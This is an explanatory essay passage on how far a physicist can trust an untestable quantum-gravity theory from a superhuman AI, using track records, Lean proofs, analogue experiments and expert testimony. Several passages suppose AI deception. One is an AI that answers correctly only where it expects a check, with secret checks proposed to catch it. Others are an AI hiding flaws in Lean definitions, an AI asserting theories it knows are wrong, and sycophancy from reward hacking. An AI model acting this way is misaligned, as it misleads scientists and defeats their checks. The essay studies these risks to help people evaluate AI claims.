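Supersymmetry also belongs on the field's record, unless there is a reason to leave it out. A defender of the record might say that supersymmetry had well-known rivals, so it wasn't similar to the Higgs mechanism in the relevant sense. With the figures above, the Higgs alone gives a new theory a 60% probability, and adding supersymmetry as a failure lowers that to 26%. Someone who decides which theories are similar after seeing how they fared can therefore get either result.

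A theory with an excellent record can also fail at a new scale. In 1867, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms are vortex rings, like smoke rings, in a perfect fluid that fills all of space. Hermann von Helmholtz had shown that vortices in such a fluid would last for ever, which would explain why atoms do, and vortices knotted in different ways could account for the different elements. Thomson built the theory on Newtonian mechanics, which had the best record in physics. By the end of the century, he and most other physicists had abandoned vortex atoms. The record of Newtonian mechanics came from objects far larger than atoms, and explaining how atoms behave turned out to require quantum mechanics.

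Physicists still dispute cosmic inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded very rapidly. It would explain why the radiation left over from the early universe has the same temperature in every direction to about one part in 100,000. In the standard big bang model the most distant regions were never in contact, but with inflation they would have been in contact before the expansion. Inflation would also explain where galaxies came from, though nobody designed it to do so. Wolf reports that Dawid and Casey McCoy see support for inflation in particle physicists' past success with a similar field, the Higgs, and in cosmologists' past success in trusting general relativity at untested scales.

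Wolf thinks this support doesn't carry over to inflation. The big bang model without inflation is consistent and fits the observations if the universe started in the right state. Inflation may explain that state better, but the tested theories don't require it the way the Standard Model required the Higgs. "Inflation" also covers many models, and one survey counted 74 of the simplest type alone. By Wolf's standard, the AI's theory falls between the Higgs and inflation. General relativity and quantum mechanics have to be reconciled somehow at the Planck energy, but no tested theory requires this particular way of doing it.

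Woit has a more general complaint. He reads Dawid as saying that people should believe theorists now because they succeeded in the past, and also that times have changed because data are so hard to get. The second claim weakens the first, because if experiments kept correcting theorists while they built their record, that record is a poor guide to how they do when experiments stop.

### Whether old successes count twice

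The philosopher Cristin Chall objected in 2018 that the meta-inductive argument adds no independent evidence. Any successor to the Standard Model has to reproduce the Standard Model's correct predictions, so physicists already count those predictions in the successor's favour. Counting them again as part of the field's record of success would count the same evidence twice. In Wolf's summary, Dawid replies that the record is separate from the data because it is a fact about how research went, which neither the old theory nor the new one predicts.

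If physicists had collected all the same data first and only then devised the Standard Model to fit them, a successor would still have to reproduce the same results, but there would be no record of theorists making risky predictions that came true. Since the record could have been different while the data stayed the same, it can carry information that the data don't, and Dawid's argument is stronger than Chall's. Chall's objection is still a useful warning about sloppy versions of the argument. A physicist who is impressed that string theory "builds on" the success of the Standard Model may only be noticing that it has to agree with the same experiments.

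### From testable claims to an untestable one

The record of a single AI system is in some ways easier to use than that of a whole field. People can keep a complete list of the system's claims, and it may make as many in a month as particle physicists made in a century. People also don't need to work out whether the system succeeded because its claims had few rivals or because its judgement was good, since either would be a reason to expect more successes of the same sort.

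Suppose the AI in the running example has made 20 claims that experimenters could test, and all 20 turned out to be right. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance that the next claim is right. After s successes in n trials, the rule puts the chance of success on the next trial at (s + 1) / (n + 2), which here is 21/22, or about 95%. This amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, and it assumes that every long-run success rate was equally likely before the first trial.

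That figure is for the next claim of the same kind, and the theory of quantum gravity may not be one. Say the physicist thinks there is a 50% chance that it is, and otherwise sees no reason to move from 30%. Credence in the theory is then:

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30 ≈ 0.63

So the record is worth 33 percentage points. The table varies the record and the chance that it transfers.

| Record on testable claims | Next claim of the same kind | Theory, if 10% likely to be of that kind | If 50% likely | If 90% likely |
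|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 right out of 20 | 95% | 37% | 63% | 89% |
| 200 right out of 200 | 99.5% | 37% | 65% | 93% |
| 20 right out of 40 | 50% | 32% | 40% | 48% |

Ten times as many successes raise credence in the middle column by only two percentage points. Even an endless run couldn't raise it above 65%, because more successes don't change the other half of the calculation. An AI developer who wants people to believe an untestable claim would do better to show that it resembles the tested ones than to add more successes to the record.

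Showing that will be hard in fundamental physics. Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries into new solutions and capabilities, new equations and laws, and new mathematical frameworks. AI has found an equation for how concentrated dark matter is, but a theory of quantum gravity may well need a new framework. They also note that Ptolemy described refraction with some accuracy while being wrong about how vision works. Twenty correct predictions about light would have been a good reason to trust his next one, but they would have been poor evidence for his account of vision.

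### How a perfect record can mislead

The 20 successes may be the ones that somebody chose to publish. In *The Refutability Gap*, Mossel (2026) argues that reports of discoveries by language models often aren't scientific claims, because outsiders have no way to show they are wrong. Researchers seldom publish the failed attempts. They often leave out the transcript, so readers can't tell how much of the idea came from whoever wrote the prompts. The supposed discovery may already have been in the training data, perhaps in another language, and nobody can search those data. Developers also keep updating their models, so even the original team may not be able to repeat the result.

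If 20 failures went unreported alongside the 20 successes, the physicist should use the bottom row of the table, which puts credence in the theory at 40% rather than 63%. Mossel wants developers to publish the training method, the training data with a search tool, the finished model and every transcript. Few companies would agree to all of that. Registering the AI's claims before anyone tests them would require much less of companies and would be enough to reveal missing failures, provided that nobody could make claims outside the register.

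Bad marking can also make a model's record look worse than it is. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026), researchers at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 physics test answers that had been marked wrong and found that the model had made a physics error in only 12. Fixing the flawed questions raised scores from as low as 30% to as high as 94%.

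Even a complete and correctly marked record may not reveal uneven ability. An AI may answer a question correctly once but get it wrong when someone asks again or changes a detail. Its errors may also cluster in one part of physics, and if none of its 20 tested claims came from that part, the 95% doesn't measure its accuracy there.

Developers reward models for correct answers largely on tasks where someone can check the answer. The resulting AI might have learned to aim for correct answers everywhere, or only where a check is likely and for merely convincing answers elsewhere. Either AI would get 20 out of 20 on testable claims, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and no record on such claims, however long, can shift the 50% chance that success carries over to untestable ones.

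The AI's record on claims that look untestable to it but that people can secretly check would be better evidence. Such claims might concern a measurement that an observatory has made but not yet published. If an AI that is reliable only when it expects a check would get these claims right 30% of the time, a single correct answer raises the chance of transfer from 50% to 76%, and credence in the theory from 63% to 80%. This assumes that the secretly checked claims are about as hard as quantum gravity and that the AI doesn't suspect a check, which will be difficult to ensure if the AI is cleverer than the people testing it.

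### Models trained only on old text

Many scientific claims that were once untestable have since been shown to be right or wrong, but it is hard to test AI models on them because the models were trained on that history. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a fairly small OpenAI model on three real episodes, such as dark energy against dust that dims distant stars, and two invented ones. In each, the model had to pick which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the evidence. It was right in 87% of trials with the real names, but in only 48%, no better than chance, when the names were disguised.

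In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues try to get around this by rewriting landmark discoveries as puzzles without their usual vocabulary. But changing the vocabulary doesn't always hide the discovery. In the experiment with the renamed episodes, the model still got relativity right every time because it could recognise the theory from the shape of one formula.

A more thorough approach is to train a model that has never encountered the discovery. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested training one on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried something similar by training a model on text from before 1900. 科技日报 reports that he gave it a description of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the thought experiment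 about a lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed and produced plausible imitations of old physics prose.

Readers notice the remark about pulses because they know what physicists later discovered. A physicist in 1900 would have had to pick it out from everything else the model wrote. A useful trial would therefore count the false theories that a model proposes with equal confidence. If the model proposed relativity and 99 false theories, Laplace's rule would give its next theory a credence of about 2%.

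Talkie was the largest of these models when it was released. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They propose testing it on later inventions and ideas, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines, but they have announced no discoveries. They found that it could write very simple computer programs after seeing a few examples. For instance, given code that encoded text with a cipher, it wrote the decoding code by changing a plus sign to a minus.

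Keeping later text out of a historical model's training data is difficult. Libraries misdate documents, and modern editors add introductions and footnotes to old books. Talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. In his description of one of his models, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla writes that the standard version was trained on some text from after 1900. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025, measuring how improbable each event is to a model and whether the model can recall it. Events after the cutoff date are more improbable to the model, as they should be. But a check on famous events could easily miss a stray paragraph about curved spacetime, and that paragraph would be enough to spoil the test Hassabis has in mind.

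These failures are weak evidence of what a superhuman AI could do, because the models are small and their training text is poor. Hla's pre-1900 model has about 3.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and talkie has 13 billion. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, training on standard machine transcriptions of old pages gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions.

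Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks the obstacle is more basic. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he argues that language models can deduce consequences and generalise from examples, but can't leap from one surprising fact to a new explanation, as Einstein did. Some later evidence suggests otherwise. In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told reporters that this was a real conceptual advance because the AI had introduced some small new abstractions, though it had still drawn on ideas already in the mathematical literature.

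Researchers can avoid both small models and old text by testing modern models on results that appeared after the models' training ended. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) does this, and counts a discovery only if the model recovers the result exactly. *InquiTree* (2026) tested AI agents on research questions from papers published before and after their training, and all but one of the models did worse on the later papers. A record compiled from older work would therefore have overstated how well most of them do on new questions. Such tests are limited because a year or two of new papers contains many modest findings but hardly ever one as important as general relativity.

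### Artificial worlds with hidden laws

When testers invent a new world for a test, models can't have seen the answers in training. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) gives models an unfamiliar physics and tests them in four stages: inferring regularities, formulating laws, making predictions and reviewing the result. Zhang fixes the test's design in advance and starts fresh sessions so that a model can't carry answers over. Scoring each stage separately shows where the reasoning fails, which a score for final answers would not.

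A model can predict accurately without having learned the law behind what it predicts. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to predict the orbits of planets, then tested whether it had learned the underlying principle. 科技日报 reports the outcome of such a test by Mullainathan and his colleagues, who used simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model produced a different law for each system, and all of them were wrong. This was a specialised model rather than a leading general-purpose one, but anyone who trusted its account of gravity because of its success with testable claims about orbits would have been misled.

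Artificial worlds could also supply the record the physicist most needs, because each trial would be a small version of the real problem. The designers could show the AI only what happens at low energies, ask it for a theory that also covers high energies, and then look up the answer. If the AI got 14 out of 20 such theories right, Laplace's rule would give 15/22, or 68%, for the next. If the physicist thinks there is an 80% chance that the theory of quantum gravity is the same kind of claim as the theories in these trials, credence in it comes to 61%, almost as high as the 63% from a perfect record on ordinary testable claims. The 80% would be hard to defend if the invented laws were all variations on known physics, so the designers would need to include some worlds with laws too strange for human physicists to work out.

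## Checking the derivation, and testing a system that stands in for the real one

The arguments so far don't depend on examining the AI's theory itself, but physicists can check its reasoning even when they can't test its predictions. Sometimes they can also experiment on a more accessible system that obeys the same equations.

The running example assumes that the theory reproduces all known results. Somebody has to derive those results from the theory's equations, and a long derivation may contain a mistake. Suppose the physicist's 30% already allows for a 20% chance that the AI's derivation has a fatal flaw, in which case the theory can't be viable. A perfect check that found no flaw would then raise the physicist's credence to 37.5%, since 0.8 × 37.5% is 30%. Checking the derivation couldn't raise it any further, because the remaining doubt is about the world.

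### What a proof assistant checks

In a proof assistant such as Lean, the user writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in a formal language. A small core program, the kernel, then accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions and assumptions. The check is the same whether a person or an AI found the proof, and nobody has to read the proof. This helps with very long proofs, such as the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic released in September 2026, which runs to 13 million lines.

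Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026) give a simple example from mechanics in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*. They define a particle as a positive mass and a velocity, and its kinetic energy as ½mv². Lean then checks a proof that the energy is never negative. The proof would fail without the condition that the mass is positive.

But if somebody mistyped the definition as ½mv⁴, Lean would still accept the theorem, because this quantity is never negative either, even though it isn't kinetic energy. Krippendorf and his co-authors therefore separate three questions: whether the proof establishes the formal statement, whether that statement expresses the intended physics, and whether the assumptions suit the system under study. Lean checks only the first. For the second, they suggest testing each definition against known special cases, symmetries and limits. For instance, testing whether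 doubling a particle's speed quadruples its kinetic energy would expose the typing error.

Writing physics out in this way has already exposed mistakes that people had missed. For example, a widely cited 2006 paper on a theory with additional Higgs particles gave a condition for the theory to be stable that overlooked some edge cases.

### A theorem about four-dimensional spheres

In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that if a reversible map connects a space to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere without tearing either, then some such map is also smooth in both directions, meaning that the map and its inverse have well-defined rates of change everywhere. A map can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. For example, the function y = x³ is smooth and has a continuous inverse, but the inverse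 has no finite rate of change at zero.

One space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly is enough to refute the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that such a space exists, with no steps left out and no assumptions beyond Lean's standard ones. OpenAI's six papers also contain results that the Lean proof doesn't cover, including the claim that infinitely many such spaces exist.

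The papers derive the main result in two ways, and the Lean proof covers only one of them. The other uses tools that the mathematician Kim Morrison helped develop. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) joked that without a Lean proof this second derivation might be "nonsense", and started a public project to write one.

People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the conjecture, but once they have, the conjecture is settled. If the model's claim had instead been that the space we live in is one of these unusual spheres, the Lean proof would have shown only that such spheres are mathematically possible.

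### Listing what a physical argument assumes

Many of the results physicists trust most have no rigorous proof. In 1994, Nathan Seiberg and Edward Witten worked out the exact low-energy behaviour of a theory related to those in the Standard Model but with extra symmetry. Physicists consider their solution as certain as anything in the field. Proving it from first principles would require constructing the underlying quantum theory mathematically, which nobody could yet do when Douglas took up the problem in *Axioms for physical reasoning* (July 2026).

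Douglas instead wrote down eight physical postulates and had Lean check that the solution follows from them. One is that the theory keeps the same form when electric and magnetic charges change places in a suitable way. Another is that its equations break down only where some charged particle loses its mass. The postulates that a theorem needs appear in it as explicit conditions. Douglas also assumed five classical theorems that nobody had yet proved in Lean, and a Lean command lists which of these any result depends on. Given these assumptions, Lean confirms that a solution exists and is unique, apart from different ways of labelling the charges.

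Lean is useful for checking work by AI because, as Douglas points out, AI's characteristic error in physics is to invent an assumption and present it as derived. A reader might miss such an assumption in an ordinary paper, but a Lean proof fails unless someone declares the assumption.

Stating the postulates so that they meant anything was surprisingly hard. Lean accepts empty assumptions, and several early versions were empty or worse. Outside reviewers noticed that one forced a quantity to be constant, which would describe a theory whose particles don't interact. Another contained an adjustable term that could absorb any discrepancy, so every candidate solution satisfied it. Douglas now checks whether someone could satisfy each assumption by working backwards from the answer. He also found that a standard textbook phrase about one of the theory's symmetries conflates two different things.

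Douglas then checked the assumptions separately from the proof. A program that shared no code with the Lean version ran 278 numerical checks, to between 30 and 40 digits. But one proposed set of mathematical axioms passed 62 of these checks before an AI model told to attack the axioms found three gaps that no numerical check could have revealed. Separately, three independent ways of calculating the theory's behaviour agree, which supports the physics.

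An AI's new theory of quantum gravity would have no such history. The AI might also write the Lean definitions and hide a flaw in them, by accident or on purpose. Suppose that of 100 derivations, 80 are sound and all pass the check, and 2 of the 20 flawed ones also pass because the definitions don't match the physics. A derivation that passes is then 98% likely to be sound, and the physicist's credence in the theory rises from 30% to 37%. If half of the flawed derivations pass, it rises only to 33%. The people relying on the proof therefore have the most need to understand the definitions, and they should have someone other than the AI write or review them.

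### How doubt about assumptions adds up

Doubt about a proof's assumptions carries over to its conclusion, even after the proof has been checked. If a conclusion depends on five independent postulates, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 0.95^5, or about 77%. The table shows how quickly this chance falls as the number of postulates grows or each one becomes less likely.

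| Independent postulates | Each 99% likely | Each 95% likely | Each 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 80% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 33% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 11% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 1% |

Postulates about what happens at the Planck energy will rarely warrant 95% confidence, and if five of them warrant 80% each, at least one is probably false.

The postulates may not be independent. If the five at 95% are either all true or all false, the chance that all are true is 95%. If no two of them can be false at once, it is 75%. Douglas's eight postulates are closely related, since physicists could in principle derive them from a few deeper ones. It would therefore be wrong to multiply their probabilities and conclude that the solution is only 66% likely to be right.

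A conclusion can also be true even if one of its postulates is false. If it has a 20% chance of being true in that case, the 77% rises to 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.2, or about 82%.

Proving one postulate from the others removes a source of doubt. If each postulate has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all are true rises from 77% with five postulates to 81% with four. Douglas did something like this for the number of points at which the theory's equations break down. Seiberg and Witten had assumed that there was one pair of such points. Douglas derived this from the other postulates, for a standard class of solutions, and found that part of the usual argument would on its own have allowed seven pairs.

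### A formula for gluons that held up

Most physicists still check derivations informally. They see whether a new result agrees with an old one where both apply, whether it has the symmetries it should have, and whether somebody can derive it by another method. A result about gluons, the particles that carry the strong force, went through all these checks in early 2026.

Physicists predict how gluons scatter by calculating an amplitude, which adds up a contribution from every way the process could happen. Each gluon has one of two kinds of spin, plus or minus. Physicists had often presumed that, in the simplest approximation, the amplitude is zero if exactly one gluon is minus. The standard argument for this relies on choosing a suitable reference direction. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) found that this choice is impossible when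 the gluons' momenta line up in a particular way, and that the amplitude then need not be zero.

Their paper gives the amplitudes for three, four, five and six gluons. The six-gluon amplitude has 32 terms, but in one special case these expressions reduce to short products. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured a formula that extends the pattern to any number of gluons, as a product whose factors are each −1, 0 or 1. A second, internal OpenAI model then proved it. That model ran for 12 hours, according to the Harvard Gazette (2026), and the physicists spent a week going through the solution by hand and writing the paper.

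The formula agrees with a standard method that builds large amplitudes out of smaller ones. It also has the required symmetries and changes in the right way as the energy of one gluon falls to zero. Nobody could see from the formula alone that it would pass these checks, so passing them was evidence that it was correct. Suppose that a physicist gave the formula a 50% chance of being correct before there was a proof, and that a wrong formula would pass each of three such checks half the time. If the checks were independent, passing all three would have a likelihood ratio of 8 and would raise the physicist's credence to 89%. Credence would rise less if the checks were related or if the AI had designed the formula to pass them.

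The paper's own authors did the checking, and two of them work for OpenAI. The physicists' praise that OpenAI published is weak evidence too, since a company chooses which comments to print. Specialists have also taken up the result, which is stronger evidence. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) explains why these amplitudes vanish in general and notes the non-zero ones as an exception.

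Nobody could measure the new amplitudes directly, because the momenta can't line up in the necessary way in ordinary spacetime. They can in a space with two time dimensions, or if the momenta are complex numbers. But the question was only what the accepted theory of gluons implies, and the checks could settle that without an experiment.

### A paper that tested for the wrong thing

Stephen Hsu's paper on nonlinear quantum mechanics shows how such checks can fail. *Physics Letters B* published it in 2025 after peer review. In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, Hsu credits GPT-5 with the main idea. He had one AI propose ideas and another criticise them, and looked for the point where they agreed.

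In nonlinear versions of quantum mechanics, unlike the ordinary theory, the rule for how a system changes depends on the state the system is in. Steven Weinberg proposed such a version in the 1980s, and Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski soon showed that it would allow faster-than-light signals, which conflict with relativity. Hsu wanted a general way to tell which nonlinear theories have this problem. Relativity lets physicists slice spacetime into successive moments in many ways, and no result should depend on the slicing. GPT-5 used this principle to derive a condition for nonlinear theories to satisfy.

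Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the condition to linear theories as well. The condition turned out to detect whether a theory is local, meaning roughly that what happens at a point depends only on conditions at that point.

| | Local theory | Nonlocal theory |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Passes | Fails |
| Nonlinear | Passes, despite conflicting with relativity | Fails |

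The problem Gisin and Polchinski identified comes from entanglement. Suppose two people far apart share a pair of entangled particles. When one measures her particle, the average value of some property of the other particle changes instantly. In Weinberg's theory, the second particle's behaviour depends on that average, so its owner could notice the change and receive a message instantly. GPT-5's condition does not take entanglement or measurement into account, so it does not detect the problem.

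A proof in Lean would not have exposed the problem, because the condition did follow from its assumptions. Oppenheim wrote in his blog post *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025) that he had no reason to doubt the mathematics. But the condition answered a different question from the one in the paper's title, which is the sort of mismatch Krippendorf and his co-authors warn about.

Checking the condition against a known case did turn up a warning sign. Hsu's paper applied it to a theory of Weinberg's type, and the theory passed. The paper explains this away by arguing that a related requirement would break down later. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri finds that argument inconclusive and suspects it is wrong.

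Kajuri, in *AI's First Physics Paper*, is less critical of the paper than Oppenheim. He thinks the condition may still be useful because it counts against a newer nonlinear theory designed to avoid faster-than-light signals. But he also cites a 1994 result that the method of arbitrary slices breaks down for quantum fields in more than two dimensions, even for the simplest kind of field. GPT-5 had not connected this result with the problem. Hsu replied that the 1994 result concerns slices that are far apart, whereas his condition concerns very small changes to a single slice. That seems a fair answer to Kajuri, but it doesn't address Oppenheim's objection.

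Oppenheim also asked the leading AI models of the time, now a year old, to review the paper, and none of them noticed the flaw. When he pointed it out, GPT-5.1 told him that his challenge was "exactly the right one". Two AIs had agreed on the idea and others had approved it, but this was very weak evidence that it was correct, perhaps because they had all learned from much the same text.

The AI's theory of quantum gravity has more in common with Hsu's paper than with the gluon formula. Physicists can check whether it agrees with general relativity at low energies, but they have no accepted theory to check it against at the Planck energy. A theorist who knows that a theory must agree with general relativity can also build in that agreement. If 80% of the wrong theories an AI proposes would also agree, finding that this one does has a likelihood ratio of only 1.25 and raises credence in it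 from 30% to 35%.

### Black holes made of fluid

The other remaining check is to experiment on a different system. In 1974, Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes give off a faint glow of heat. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, this glow is about 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero. It can't be detected against the radiation left over from the early universe, which is at 2.7 degrees.

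William Unruh noticed in 1981 that a flowing fluid can have something like a black hole's horizon. If the fluid speeds up until it moves faster than sound, no sound from beyond that point can travel back upstream, just as no light can escape from inside a black hole. Sound waves near that point obey the same equation as a simple field near a black hole. Hawking's calculation therefore predicts that the fluid gives off faint sound with a thermal spectrum.

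Experimenters have since looked for this effect. Silke Weinfurtner, Unruh and their colleagues sent waves against a current in a tank of water, and reported in 2011 that the waves changed at the horizon as the theory predicts. Jeff Steinhauer's group in Israel used a cloud of extremely cold atoms, part of which flowed faster than the speed of sound in the cloud. In 2016 he reported that sound emerged from the horizon without anyone sending waves in, and in 2019 the group reported that this sound had the predicted temperature.

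These experiments bear on a weakness in Hawking's argument. Physicists who trace the outgoing radiation back in time find that it began very close to the horizon, with wavelengths shorter than any at which they know the laws of physics. Unknown effects at those wavelengths might prevent the radiation. The calculation for fluids has a similar weakness, because the equation for sound fails at distances comparable to the gaps between atoms. If the fluid gives off the radiation anyway, its short-distance physics evidently doesn't prevent it.

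The philosophers Radin Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg argued in 2017 that such experiments can confirm Hawking radiation in real black holes. They agree that sharing an equation is not enough, so they add a theoretical argument that the radiation is universal, meaning that under fairly general conditions it doesn't depend on the short-distance details. Because this argument applies to both fluids and black holes, an experiment that supports it in a fluid also gives some support to Hawking's prediction.

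Karen Crowther, Niels Linnemann and Christian Wüthrich object that this assumes what is at issue. The experiment is evidence about black holes only if the universality argument applies to them. But a sceptic doubts that the argument's conditions hold in a black hole, and no measurement on a fluid can show that they do.

### How much a stand-in can show

Suppose a physicist gives a 40% chance to the claim that short-distance details never matter, in fluids or in black holes. If the claim is true, both give off Hawking radiation. If it is false, the physicist thinks a fluid still has a 50% chance of giving it off and a black hole has a 20% chance. Together, these estimates give black holes a 52% chance of radiating.

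Now an experiment finds the radiation in a fluid. In 100 situations like this one, the experiment would find it in all 40 where the details never matter and in 30 of the other 60. The physicist's credence in the general claim therefore rises from 40% to 57% (40 out of 70), and credence that black holes radiate rises from 52% to 66%.

Crowther and her colleagues would reject the starting point because it assumes that a single claim covers both fluids and black holes. Suppose the physicist thinks there is only a 10% chance that the two are connected in this way, and that otherwise the fluid has no bearing on black holes. The experiment then raises credence in Hawking radiation from black holes from 52% to about 53%. It can't raise the 10%, because the fluid was equally likely to radiate with or without the connection.

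So they are right that the connection has to come from somewhere else. But the physicist doesn't have to assume that it holds, because if there is any chance that it does, the experiments provide some confirmation, however slight. The circularity is a much better objection to the claim that the experiments provide strong support.

Repeating the experiment in other materials would give only limited support to the claim about black holes. Results from water, cold atoms and light in glass would together make a good case that the radiation is universal among materials. But all of these materials sit in ordinary spacetime, and at a black hole's horizon spacetime itself may behave differently at short distances. AI developers have a similar problem when they study dangerous behaviour in small models that stand in for larger ones.

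An analogue experiment would give even less support to the AI's theory. Suppose the AI designs a cloud of cold atoms that obeys the theory's equations, and the atoms behave as it predicted. An experimenter could set up atoms to obey the equations of a wrong theory just as well. In Hawking's case, physicists had independent evidence for general relativity outside the black hole, and their doubt was whether unknown physics at short distances would spoil the calculation. The AI's theory is itself a proposal about that unknown physics. The experiment would only compute the theory's consequences, so a match with the AI's prediction would be another check on the derivation, and even a perfect result could not take the physicist past 38%.

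## The AI's word as evidence

After checking the derivation, the physicist still has most of their original doubt. But the AI also asserts that its theory is right, and a superhuman AI would know more physics than anyone questioning it. Its assertion might be good evidence, as a doctor's opinion is for a patient who can't read a scan.

### Depending on experts

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that people can have good reason to believe a claim without having any of the evidence for it, as long as they have good reason to think that someone else does. His example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. If scientists can't know something on another person's word, nobody knew the result of that experiment.

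Hardwig argued in 1991 that this kind of trust requires the expert to be truthful, competent, conscientious and realistic about the limits of their own knowledge. A layperson can seldom check these qualities directly, so Hardwig concluded that scientific knowledge depends partly on scientists' character. In people these qualities often go together closely enough that a general impression of someone is useful. There is less reason to expect this of an AI, which might be brilliant at physics and still assert things it has concluded are false.

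### What one assertion is worth

Suppose the AI asserts 90% of the right theories it considers and 10% of the wrong ones. In 100 situations like the physicist's, the theory is right in 30, and the AI asserts it in 27 of them. It is wrong in the other 70, and the AI asserts it in 7 of them. So 27 of the 34 asserted theories are right, and the physicist's credence rises from 30% to 79%.

Now suppose that the AI's developers trained it by rewarding answers that human judges approved of. The judges couldn't tell right theories of quantum gravity from wrong ones, so they approved whatever sounded convincing. The AI now asserts 60% of the wrong theories, or 42, alongside the 27 right ones, and the physicist's credence reaches only 39%. Developers train models to produce work that people prefer, and *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) notes that such models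 tend to agree with their users.

The 60% could have two causes. The training may have damaged the AI's judgement, so that it sincerely mistakes 42 of the 70 wrong theories for right ones. Or its judgement may be as good as ever, and it asserts 7 wrong theories by mistake and another 35 that it has recognised as wrong. The assertion looks the same either way, so the physicist's confidence in it should be 39%. Getting the AI to report its real conclusions would bring that confidence back to 79% if the problem is dishonesty, but would leave it at 39% if the problem is competence.

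Calibration is also separate from how informative an AI's claims are. An AI is well calibrated if the claims to which it gives a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. An AI that gave every theory a probability of 30% would be perfectly calibrated if 30% of theories were right, but a physicist would learn nothing from it. An AI that gave 99% to every theory it asserted, and was right in 79% of cases, would be badly calibrated but much more useful, because the physicist could read its 99% as 79%. That correction requires knowing how often its 99% claims are right, which nobody knows for untestable claims.

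People sometimes gauge a model's confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly and counting how often it gives the same answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tried this on 46 difficult science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both usually did so consistently. The sample is tiny, but it shows that an answer a model gives consistently can still be wrong.

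### Judging an expert from outside

Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a novice could decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. He listed five kinds of evidence:

1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. agreement from other experts
3. assessments by people qualified to judge the experts, including degrees and other credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
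5. their track records

Goldman thought track records were the most promising kind of evidence. A novice who has no idea how astronomers predict an eclipse can still go outside at the stated time and look. The AI's record on testable claims helps in the same way, but only to the extent that its accuracy on those claims carries over to quantum gravity.

An AI's arguments are less helpful as evidence. Goldman accepted that a novice often can't assess experts' arguments, but thought the novice could at least notice which expert had a ready answer to every objection. A superhuman AI would have ready answers whether its theory was right or wrong, so its skill in debating people would have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

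The AI's credentials are hard to assess because nobody is better at physics than the AI. Examiners can test it on questions they know the answers to, and passing is some evidence that it is reliable, but nobody knows the answer to the question its claim addresses.

Evidence about an AI's interests is more useful, because outsiders could gather it without understanding the theory. An AI has no salary or career to protect, which Benjamin Lange (2025) mentions in *Epistemic Deference to AI* as one attraction of relying on AI instead of human experts. This isn't obviously an advantage, since training can give an AI something that works like an interest in approval, and the company selling it has a financial interest. If the training records showed that nobody had ever rewarded the AI for convincing people of a physical theory, the physicist would have some reason to think that the 60% was too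 pessimistic. They couldn't be sure, because a habit learned on other tasks might carry over.

That leaves agreement from other experts, who in this case would mostly be other AIs.

### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

Even an honest AI might be unable to explain its theory to people. Computer simulations raise a similar problem because they involve far too many steps for anyone to follow. The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that people are still justified in believing a simulation's results if the process that produces them is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Scientists can establish reliability by checking the program and comparing its output with measurements, seeing whether the results survive small changes, looking at how similar simulations have done, and drawing on expert knowledge. Durán and Karin Jongsma later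 made a similar case for medical AI.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that experts certify an AI's performance by testing its predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, rather than rely on tools that explain its decisions. Many of these tools use a second, simpler model that only approximates the AI, so the explanation may not describe what the AI did. Certification makes sense for an AI that reads scans, because a biopsy will show whether it was right, but no comparable test exists for an AI's theory about the Planck energy.

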